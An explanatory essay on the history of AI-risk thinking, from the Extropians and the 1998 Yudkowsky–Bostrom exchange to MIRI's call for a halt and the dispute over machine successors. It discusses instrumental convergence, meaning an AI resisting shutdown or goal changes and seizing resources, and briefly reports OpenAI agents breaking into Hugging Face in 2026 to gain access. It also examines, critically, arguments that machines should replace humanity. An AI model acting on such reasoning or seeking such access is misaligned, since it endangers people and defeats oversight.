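Max More, an English philosopher, helped set up a cryonics organisation in Britain in 1986 and moved from Oxford to Los Angeles the following year. In 1988 he started *Extropy*, a magazine whose first few issues were subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock". He later founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell, and in the 1990s the institute opened the mailing list on which Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued.

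"Extropy" is meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order and vitality, together with its capacity and drive to improve. A person or a civilisation could have more or less of it. Extropians tried to increase it through rational thinking and what More called practical optimism. He insisted that his principles committed nobody to particular technologies, but members generally looked forward to very long lives, nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) and uploading (copying a mind from a brain into a computer). By More's definition, which does not mention kindness, a superintelligence would be about the most extropic thing anyone could make.

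Members disagreed about when superhuman minds would arrive and how much anyone could know about them beforehand. When members debated Vinge's Singularity on the list in September 1998, More and the economist Robin Hanson both disputed his timing. Finney (1998), a programmer, thought that people might be like ants beside the new minds and still predict some of their behavior, as ants can predict some of ours. The board closed the institute in 2006, saying its mission was "essentially completed".

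### Yudkowsky in a hurry

Yudkowsky was seventeen in November 1996, when he told the list about his new web page, *Staring into the Singularity*. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called it interim because he thought that nobody yet knew the real one. Twelve years later, Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the argument he had believed in 1997:

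1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. That possibility cannot favour one choice over another, so we can ignore it.
3. If it has one, people have failed to find it in thousands of years of trying, and we probably need a superintelligence to find it for us.
4. So we should build a superintelligence.

He also had an answer for anyone who said the machine might kill everybody. He argued that either killing everybody would be right, or nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

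This answer leaves out the case that now worries people most, in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky later traced the mistake to an unnoticed assumption that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He warned that he might not be remembering the argument accurately, but his messages from the time contain much of the same reasoning.

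In September 1998, for example, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had once been sure the "Powers", meaning superintelligences, would be ethical, and had taken this to mean that he would survive and become one. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms", and he was prepared to accept that. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater?" he asked. He wrote that his commitment would hardly change if the probabilities of the various outcomes were anywhere between 0 and 90 per cent.

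Yudkowsky was hasty even though he had thought about extinction, because he had decided to trust the machine's judgement over his own. He already believed that superintelligence would be powerful, so more evidence of that could not have changed his mind. For that, he had to stop believing that a very intelligent mind would also be good.

### The argument with Bostrom

In December 1998 Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, told the list that Yudkowsky's argument was unsound and rejected the premise that nobody knows what objective morality is (Bostrom 1998). In another message he pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on what it wanted. He concluded that its builders should give it strong moral drives and make it value human survival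 highly.

On 6 December, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". The builders might choose wrong or conflicting values. He challenged Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine whose definition was so rigid that it would keep people alive for ever but forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. As the machine improved itself, any errors in its original values would either cancel out or grow, and nobody could tell which. He preferred to program an AI to look for correct answers and leave the morality to it. He added that making sure superintelligences would be kind to humans would itself be immoral.

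The next day, Bostrom (1998) answered that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by words such as "good" and how they intend to apply them. Another member, John Clark, thought that hard-wired rules might drive an AI insane and that nobody could outwit something so much cleverer. Bostrom replied that the trick was to choose the machines' values so that "they wouldn't *want* to hurt us". He wrote that police are unnecessary if nobody wants to commit crimes.

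Bostrom made the stronger argument about motives. There have been plenty of clever villains in history, while Yudkowsky could only "hope and pray" that a machine's values would converge on the right ones. But Yudkowsky's worry about getting the values wrong was reasonable, and Bostrom's reply does not fully answer it. A machine that understands what people mean by "good" will act on it only if it already has the goal of doing what they mean, and someone has to give it that goal.

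The two positions are compatible, and together they are more frightening than either alone. If intelligence does not make a machine good, and nobody knows how to specify goodness for it, a superintelligence is dangerous unless its makers solve that problem. Yudkowsky came to hold roughly this view about five years later.

### An institute to speed things up

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person that would redesign itself until it was more intelligent. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target but thought 2005 would be better. At the time, his main argument for building AI quickly was the danger of extinction. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons capable of killing everyone, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent that.

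In the plan, Yudkowsky also hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. He wrote that supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". Some laws, he wrote, might force the project to move to Australia or even China. He expected opponents to accuse the project of plotting to end humanity, whatever its members said.

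In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI. But within a year he had begun to write about what an AI would want. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described how to design a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI and how its psychology would probably differ from ours. This was already a large concession to Bostrom, although Yudkowsky regarded it at the time as a precaution. He reasoned that people should build a design they knew would be friendly rather than one that might not be. He still doubted that a real superintelligence could devote itself to turning everything within reach into paperclips.

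### The reversal

LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* places his change of mind between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, says it finally came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a physical effect that made a certain outcome happen without any thought. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which produced the eye without foresight. The story gave him a third example, and he saw that all three push the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

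The concept of an optimization process mattered because the word "goal" makes people imagine a person, who may come to see that a foolish goal is foolish. An optimization process ranks outcomes by some rule and steers towards those that rank highest. Its makers could give it almost any rule, including one that counts paperclips, and it will not evaluate that rule unless they have built it to do so.

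Yudkowsky then re-examined the AI he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". As far as the design made sense, the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably this is because a machine that has not yet determined its purpose can still collect things useful for any purpose, and has no rule for when to stop.

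One of the main arguments about AI risk owes something to an unfinished story, which is a little awkward. The story gave him an example that helped him define a concept, and anyone can check that concept against natural selection. He was not generalising from fictional evidence, which would mean treating the story's events as if they had happened.

Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted on 30 September, that the discovery meant he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." From then on he wanted to know how to make an AI safe before anyone built a powerful one. He had not given up on improving people. In December 2002, around the time of the reversal, he wrote that he would like research organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, though he thought they would need at least $100 million a year.

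Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that making AI safe would probably take longer than making it powerful, so a small group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race, and its work would be unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added to a finished machine, and that researchers who kept watching their rivals would never see what they needed to do to achieve it. Legg was right about the race, since DeepMind became one of the leading AI developers and the institute did not. But another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, sensibly answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan will lead to a good outcome.

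### From Friendly AI to a halt

By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute was still part of the transhumanist world. From 2006 it ran a conference called the Singularity Summit with money from the investor Peter Thiel, and a San Francisco newspaper described the first one as a coming-out party for transhumanism. In December 2012 it sold the conference and its own name, and the next month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

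MIRI spent years on the mathematics of safe AI. In January 2024 it announced that it had shifted its priorities to policy and public communication because it had concluded that further AI development will lead to human extinction by default. It now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better. In 1998 Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck, which people could only "get run over trying to slow down", and in 2000 he had planned to evade regulation. He had stopped trusting in the machine's morality by about 2003, but the institute took some twenty more years to make halting AI development its main work.

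In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, so they do not directly choose a system's goals and cannot reliably read them afterwards. The system may therefore have goals its developers never intended, and a superintelligence would be able to achieve them.

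It is easy to accept that developers cannot guarantee what goals their systems will have, but the book's title claims much more. For everyone to die, the system's unintended goals must leave no room for people, and it must be strong enough to defeat humanity, perhaps at its first attempt, before smaller failures have taught anyone how to prevent a large one. One can think both conditions quite possible and still consider near-certainty unjustified. But even a chance of extinction far below certainty would be a good reason to want the halt.

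### Why missing a posthuman future counts as a disaster

Bostrom's thinking also started from transhumanism, though he never shared Yudkowsky's faith that the machine would act morally. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, the year of their exchange. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the field the term "existential risk", which it defined as anything that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided such disasters into four kinds.

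| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly | Somebody releases tiny self-copying machines that destroy the biosphere |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never become posthuman | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable | One uploaded mind improves itself, takes over and imposes its own preferences |
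| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything unproductive, such as play |

Most people would agree that a bang is a catastrophe, but a crunch is harder to accept as one. Bostrom would count it as an existential disaster if humanity could never develop any further, even if it survived in peace for a million years with good food and music.

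His reason comes from how he classifies risks. He calls a risk "terminal" if it either kills its victims or cripples them so that they have sharply less potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, death is a terminal outcome, and so is life in prison, even if the prisoner is healthy and lives to ninety. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humanity as a whole, so on his view it includes the risk that humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.

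The comparison works well if people want to become posthuman. But a prisoner usually wants to leave, whereas many people don't want a redesigned body or a thousand-year life. Bostrom could reply that potential does not depend on what people want now, since nobody in the Stone Age aspired to literature. That is fair, but it means judging humanity's future by how good a posthuman life would be. Transhumanists are confident that it could be very good, while others may doubt it, and this disagreement can't be resolved by the definition.

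The definition also leads to an odd defence of technology. Bostrom says we should not blame technology for the great risks it creates, because without it our chance of avoiding existential disaster would be zero. This is true only because he defines the failure to develop technology as a disaster. But he thought crunches much less likely than bangs, so someone who didn't count crunches as disasters could still accept most of his estimate, which put the chance of an existential disaster at 25 per cent or more.

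The paper presents AI as both a threat and a remedy. In one example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom refers readers to Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis, so by then each was influencing the other. Yet he also says it is desirable to get superintelligence early, because its dangers will come at some point anyway and it could help with other dangers, especially those of nanotechnology. In 2002 he and the Singularity Institute largely agreed that superintelligence should arrive before nanotechnology.

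His main advice to governments was to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, so that the protective ones arrive first. If a country refused to join effective controls on a technology that would let almost anyone destroy the biosphere, he thought other states should ultimately use force against it, even if it had not attacked anybody. That is a serious step to base on a forecast, and he himself had stressed how uncertain such forecasts are.

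Bostrom considered it extremely unlikely that humanity would die out fighting machines of roughly human intelligence, although the idea was common in the media. He suspected that fiction distorts everybody's sense of what is plausible, which he called the good-story bias. Films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, because nobody would enjoy watching it, so a dull catastrophe seems less realistic than an exciting one.

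### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered an argument for settling space quickly. The energy of stars burning now could support worthwhile lives, and every delay wastes some of it. He supposed that our region of the universe, the Virgo Supercluster, has 10^13 stars and that an average star could support 10^10 biological people, for a total of 10^23. If each lives for about a century, roughly 3 × 10^13 (thirty trillion) possible lives are lost with every second of delay. For simulated people running on star-powered computers, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

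A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, might conclude that technology should advance at top speed. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Let V be the value of one year of a settled universe, T the number of years it lasts and p the probability that we ever get there. The expected value of the future is then pVT. A delay of d years costs pVd, while raising the probability by Δp gains ΔpVT. The two are equal when

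d = (Δp / p) × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and p is close to 1, raising p by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, the minimum Bostrom gives. If p is only 75 per cent, the highest value consistent with his 2002 estimate, the figure rises to about 13 million. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it improves our chances by more than one in a hundred million.

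V has dropped out of the equation, so the trillions of lives a second mean that a great deal is at stake but do not affect the comparison between speed and safety. The ratio depends on how long the future lasts. According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers have often used Bostrom's phrase for the value lost by never settling space, although he coined it for the value lost by settling it late.

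Bostrom's conclusion depends on several moral premises. Failing to create a happy person must count as a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it. One person's welfare must not count for less because many others are also happy. People must be willing to act on expected value, even when they can change the probability only slightly. Future lives must count for about as much as present ones. Bostrom says the argument still works with some discounting of the future, but it does not work with much. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before, the billion years are worth only as much as the first hundred would be without discounting, and a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies a delay of about one year.

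The argument also has a factual premise, that a civilisation that reaches the stars will be safe. If it faced a 1 per cent chance of destruction every century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, and a percentage point would be worth about a century of delay instead of 10 million years. That would still justify waiting a decade for a safer machine.

The argument favours delay but not a permanent ban, because Bostrom's definition of existential disaster includes never becoming posthuman. This reasoning fits MIRI's proposal to halt development until people understand the technology better. A treaty permanently outlawing superintelligence would fit less well, unless people had another way to realise their potential.

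### Intelligence, goals and power

None of this shows that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom's *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, gave a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years, but that is a claim about timing. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gave the main reasons to expect danger, and he made them central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

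The orthogonality thesis is that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant mind could want nothing except paperclips, for example, though a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is a more general form of what Bostrom had told Yudkowsky in 1998. Yudkowsky believed then that moral truths would motivate every mind that understood them, and the thesis would be false if he were right.

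According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will make fewer if somebody switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, energy and metal, which would help it make more. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or cure a disease. Even if the machine doesn't hate people, they are in its way because they might stop it and because they use materials and energy that it could use.

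Both theses are plausible, but they prove less than readers sometimes suppose. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build, and a company can try to train a system to be helpful. Instrumental convergence describes reasons, which other reasons may outweigh. A machine whose goal is one cup of coffee gains little from conquering the world, and a machine that would probably lose a fight may do better by cooperating. The danger is greatest when a goal has no natural limit and the machine is much stronger than those who might resist it. Bostrom assumed such strength in his example of the solar-system calculator, where the machine's intelligence gives it the power to carry out its plan. An intelligence explosion would be one way for a machine to gain that much power.

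The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 provide some evidence for the thesis. They had no known ambition to rule, but extra access was useful for their task, as the thesis would predict. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour will be in much more capable systems, though it counts against the idea that only a malicious machine would seek power.

Bostrom wrote the book at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded at Oxford in 2005 and whose funders included Elon Musk. The institute's researchers advised government bodies in Britain, the United States, Sweden, Singapore and Belgium. Officials certainly heard these ideas, but those meetings don't show whether the advice changed any decision. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, which its staff blamed on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy.

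### What someone who rejects transhumanism can accept

A person who wants no part of a posthuman future can accept both theses of the 2014 book, because they concern what machines might do, not what people should become. Such a person can also accept that extinction would be terrible for those who die. By the figures in Bostrom's 2003 paper, sudden extinction would take an average of forty years from each of about six billion people, so one percentage point of risk amounts to 60 million expected deaths. By comparison, about 55 million people died each year from all causes, at the rate of 150,000 deaths a day given in his 2002 paper. A government that cared only about its living citizens would have reason enough to reduce such a risk.

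Other parts of the argument do depend on transhumanist values. Without them, it is hard to see why a peaceful but unchanging human future would be a catastrophe. The astronomical numbers depend on them only partly. Bostrom's lower figure assumes ordinary biological people, so it requires no posthumans, but it still relies on the hope of settling the stars and the view that we lose something when possible people never exist.

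Transhumanist hopes can also be a reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Bostrom recognised this in 2003, when he considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. If superintelligence might cure ageing, they must weigh the risk that it kills everyone against the certainty that many will die while they wait. In the most favourable case for haste, a safe superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 55 million people would then die during a year's delay, which would be worth accepting only if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points. In the calculation that counts all future people, a cut of one in a billion was enough to justify the same delay. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence to cure ageing has much less to lose by waiting.

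## Should machines replace us? The dispute from Moravec to Musk

By the early 2000s Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought that a machine that wiped out humanity would be a catastrophe. Some engineers think it need not be, and welcome the prospect of a machine successor, an artificial mind that takes humanity's place, much as parents welcome a child who outdoes them. Other people hope to join the machines, and a few want to stop building them. The statements in this dispute range from worked-out arguments in books to single sentences on social media and secondhand reports of what somebody said at a party.

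### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, who ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for machine successors in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not regard this as oblivion. He wanted to preserve culture, which people first passed on only by example and speech, then through books, and now increasingly through computers. He argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can continue without people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

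Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, estimated when this might happen. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each ten times a second, and a computer needed about 100 instructions to compute each signal once, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got ten trillion instructions a second. The price of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, and a personal computer in forty.

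The compromise was a guess, but using either of the other two multipliers would move the dates by only about seven years. Supercomputers reached ten trillion calculations a second soon after 2000, and graphics cards in home computers can now do the same. Moravec was less accurate about robots, expecting cheap general-purpose ones by about 2000. He also expected "superb intellectual capabilities" to be sold wholesale by 2030, which is close to what AI companies now offer, although he thought artificial neural networks worked best for simple learning of the kind slugs can do.

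None of this shows that the successors would be worth having. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) noticed that Moravec first put a robot's "pain" in quotation marks, meaning a signal that interrupts whatever the robot is doing. Moravec then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if the robot really suffered. He did say in the book that he expected machines to become conscious, starting from their internal models of the world. But a program can keep a model of a room without experiencing anything, and a culture carried on by machines that felt nothing would have no one to experience it.

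### Cosmists, offspring and a quarrel at a party

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that a war over whether to build godlike machines would kill billions of people later this century. He called those who want to build the machines "Cosmists" and those who want to prevent it "Terrans". He had sided with the Cosmists in a 1999 magazine interview, saying that "humans should not stand in the way of a higher form of evolution". But evolution does not rank forms of life by worth, so in calling the machines "higher" he assumed, without proving it, that they should replace us.

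Richard Sutton has given a more careful argument. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field, for work on machines that learn by trial and error. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
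2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that power will pass to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because countries with no common government have agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without having to agree about anything else. Clever people often work for less clever ones, which weakens the fourth reason as it does Turing's prediction that machines would take control. The fourth reason is more plausible, though, for machines that think thousands of times faster than we do. Even if the transfer of power is inevitable, it could still be bad, as most people believe death is.

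Sutton welcomes succession for separate reasons. He describes a universe that went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings that can design others. He thinks we should be proud of our part in this, and that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to trust AIs with the future, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to leave the future to them. He wanted people to try to give AIs good values, as parents usually do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but he agreed that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because if most people refuse, it will either not happen or not be voluntary.

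He has sounded less cautious elsewhere. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a newspaper interviewer who asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but it doesn't address why people object to being killed, which seldom has to do with their DNA. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged his audience to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

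We know about the quarrel between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk secondhand. The physicist Max Tegmark described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In a passage quoted in Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, Tegmark writes that Page sees digital life as a "natural and desirable next step" in the evolution of the cosmos, and argues that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free. The passage includes no reason for that near-certainty. Page reportedly called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who thinks less of a mind merely because it is not human. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the accusation to 2015. The quarrel may have mattered more than any of the books, because Musk has said that Page's attitude was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI that year.

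### Joining the machines

Moravec found it disappointing that people might live for ages only to be "grandly upstaged" by their machines, so he described an operation that would let them keep up. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to replace that layer with the program for a moment. If everything feels the same, the surgeon makes the change permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

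Pressing the button cannot show the patient whether some experience has gone missing. A good program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, so the patient will report no difference either way. Moravec also expected people to copy themselves and merge their memories with other people's until life, death and identity "lose their present meaning". The person who wanted to avoid being upstaged might no longer exist by then. Leithauser suggested that when man makes himself immortal "he makes himself extinct".

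The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045. Tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect its neurons to computers, and the artificial part of each person's thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part. He expected this to produce a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". On this view, machines would not replace people, because people would become machines.

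Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, published an essay called "The Merge" in December 2017. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better to have one team. People could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge. He thought the merge had already begun, since phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. But obeying a phone does not give someone its abilities, and his example sounds more like the dependence Butler described than a way to escape it.

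Musk gave the same reason for Neuralink, his company that makes brain implants. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he said humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" from AI. Neuralink's stated mission, however, is first to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs and then to "unlock human potential tomorrow". So far its implants have let paralysed people control computers by thought, but they are far from enabling humans to keep up with a superintelligence.

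Moravec himself had pointed out the problem with a partial merger, which is that neurons are slow. They switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while even the computer parts of 1989 switched billions of times. He therefore thought a genetically improved human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". A brain with an implant has the same handicap, so a competitor without a brain would be faster. Machines would still get ahead of people who kept their brains in the merger, and people may reasonably doubt that they would survive a merger that did without the brain.

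### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop developing such machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a hotel bar in 1998, where Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, which quoted a passage about people who let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Readers learned only on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning, which is similar to what Butler wrote in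 1863.

Joy found a second argument in Moravec's later book *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals, which were slightly better competitors, wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials. In a completely free market, robot industries would likewise bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, even without any hostility towards people. Moravec thought governments could prevent this by taxing the robots' output to support people, "perhaps for a long while". People who owned land or shares in the robot companies would also grow richer as prices rose. But both protections depend on the robots continuing to respect human laws, as Moravec partly recognised when he wrote that our main job would be to keep the robot industries cooperative.

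Joy himself argued that a bomb goes off only once, whereas a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might copy itself. Building one might also take only knowledge, without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". A summary circulated by IATP, an American farm policy institute, gives his precedent as the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. That precedent is mixed. The Americans did give up these weapons in 1969, and an international ban took effect in 1975, but the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme.

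In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible, but he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, results from miniaturisation in thousands of separate projects, so nobody could ban it without also losing medical treatments. A ban would also drive the work underground and leave it to "less stable, less responsible practitioners". Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and any machine that did copy itself would have to get its instructions from a secure central server. He was reassured by the limited harm from computer viruses, which he put at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks.

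This reply is good on nanotechnology but poor on intelligent machines. Kurzweil lists robots cleverer than us among Joy's dangers, but his detailed safeguards are for things that copy themselves, and a superintelligence might get around a central server. People can defeat computer viruses because they are cleverer than the viruses, an advantage they would not have over a superintelligence. His warning about underground work also applies less well to today's most powerful AI, because developers train it on thousands of expensive chips in data centres that are hard to hide, although better methods may change that.

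MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) called it arrogant to think that human logic can anticipate what research will lead to. If so, it is equally arrogant to be sure that the research will turn out well.

Congress did the opposite of what Joy proposed. A law of December 2003 authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. It also required officials to consider society's concerns, including the technology's use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", but did not stop any research. Kurzweil had testified to a House committee that April, so the dispute had reached the people writing the law. But worries about nanotechnology were older than Joy's essay, which may not have influenced the clause.

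### Testing the case for succession

Without the history of the universe, the case for machine successors comes to this:

1. What makes a being matter is its mind, and especially what it can experience. Its species and its material do not matter in themselves.
2. Machine minds could have far more of what matters than human minds do.
3. We ought to bring about the future that contains the most of what matters.
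4. So, if machines would have more of it than we would, we ought to let them replace us.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, defended a similar view in September 2025 at a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". According to Vox, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether we should insist on carrying the flame if AI could spread it much further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but they did not necessarily agree with him.

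The first premise is attractive because it would be odd to say that suffering matters less when it happens in silicon, which is why being called "speciesist" stings. But it doesn't make people interchangeable. Parents can believe that other people's children matter as much as their own and still be unwilling to swap them. Vox's article objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a fair answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, but it can't show that conscious machines would count for less, because they would be valuable to themselves too.

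The second premise does assume that machines will be conscious. Superintelligence is defined by performance, so a machine could outdo every scientist without feeling anything. George Eliot imagined something similar in a dialogue about a planet run by unconscious machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* argues that AI successors would be more acceptable if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and had art and curiosity. It notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that present AI systems have nothing like them. Nobody knows whether a machine would need them to be conscious. If Searle was right, replacing humanity with machines would leave nobody to whom anything mattered.

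A determined successionist might accept that risk. Suppose a future of conscious machines would be worth R times a human one, a future of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, and the chance that they are conscious is p. Replacing people then has the higher expected value whenever

p × R > 1

If R is a million, any chance better than one in a million is enough.

However, there are more than these two options. Machines could settle other stars while people kept this one. On Bostrom's figure of 10^13 stars in our region of the universe, the machines would give up only one ten-trillionth of what they could have had. People could also wait until they understood consciousness better, and if the future lasts a billion years, each year of waiting would lose about a billionth of it. So even someone who accepts all three premises has hardly any reason to want people gone. At most, the argument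 supports creating conscious machines alongside people. Moravec might reply that the machines would take our star anyway, but that is a reason to fear them and doesn't show that we should let them take it.

The third premise is the one that would allow replacement without consent. If only the total matters, people's refusal counts only to the extent that overriding it makes them unhappy. The premise would also let a doctor painlessly kill a healthy patient to create a happier one, which almost everybody rejects. If we add that nobody may kill or dispossess people to improve the total, the argument can recommend only a voluntary succession. People could choose to have no children or to undergo Moravec's operation, but those who refused would still be here, so humanity would be replaced only if everyone agreed.

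Consent is also a problem for those who want to merge with machines. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, part of a wider attack on transhumanism, Torres (2026) argues that many people who reject replacement by AI still want posthumans to take over, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Whether AI or posthumans take over may not matter much to someone who does not want to be transformed. Bernal had already imagined ordinary humans living in a zoo run by transformed ones.

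### Musk and the bootloader

Musk took humanity's side in the quarrel with Page. He had already posted in August 2014 that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", though he thought it increasingly probable. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads the main software, then has no further function. Arena's *The Silicon Man* compares this with an April 2025 post in which Musk wrote that humanity increasingly appears to be a bootloader and no longer mentioned hoping otherwise.

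Musk's longer statements are better evidence of what he thinks. In 2024 he said less than 1 per cent of intelligence would eventually be biological, and that this biological part could serve as a "backstop" in case silicon proved brittle. In a later interview with Patel and the businessman John Collison, he called himself very pro-human and wanted people to be "along for the ride", but he did not expect them to stay in charge. His plan was to build AIs that would support human flourishing of their own accord. Shapira, in *Elon Musk's Insane Plan for Surviving AI Takeover*, called the plan dangerously flimsy. It depends on choosing a machine's values correctly, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom were already arguing about in 1998.

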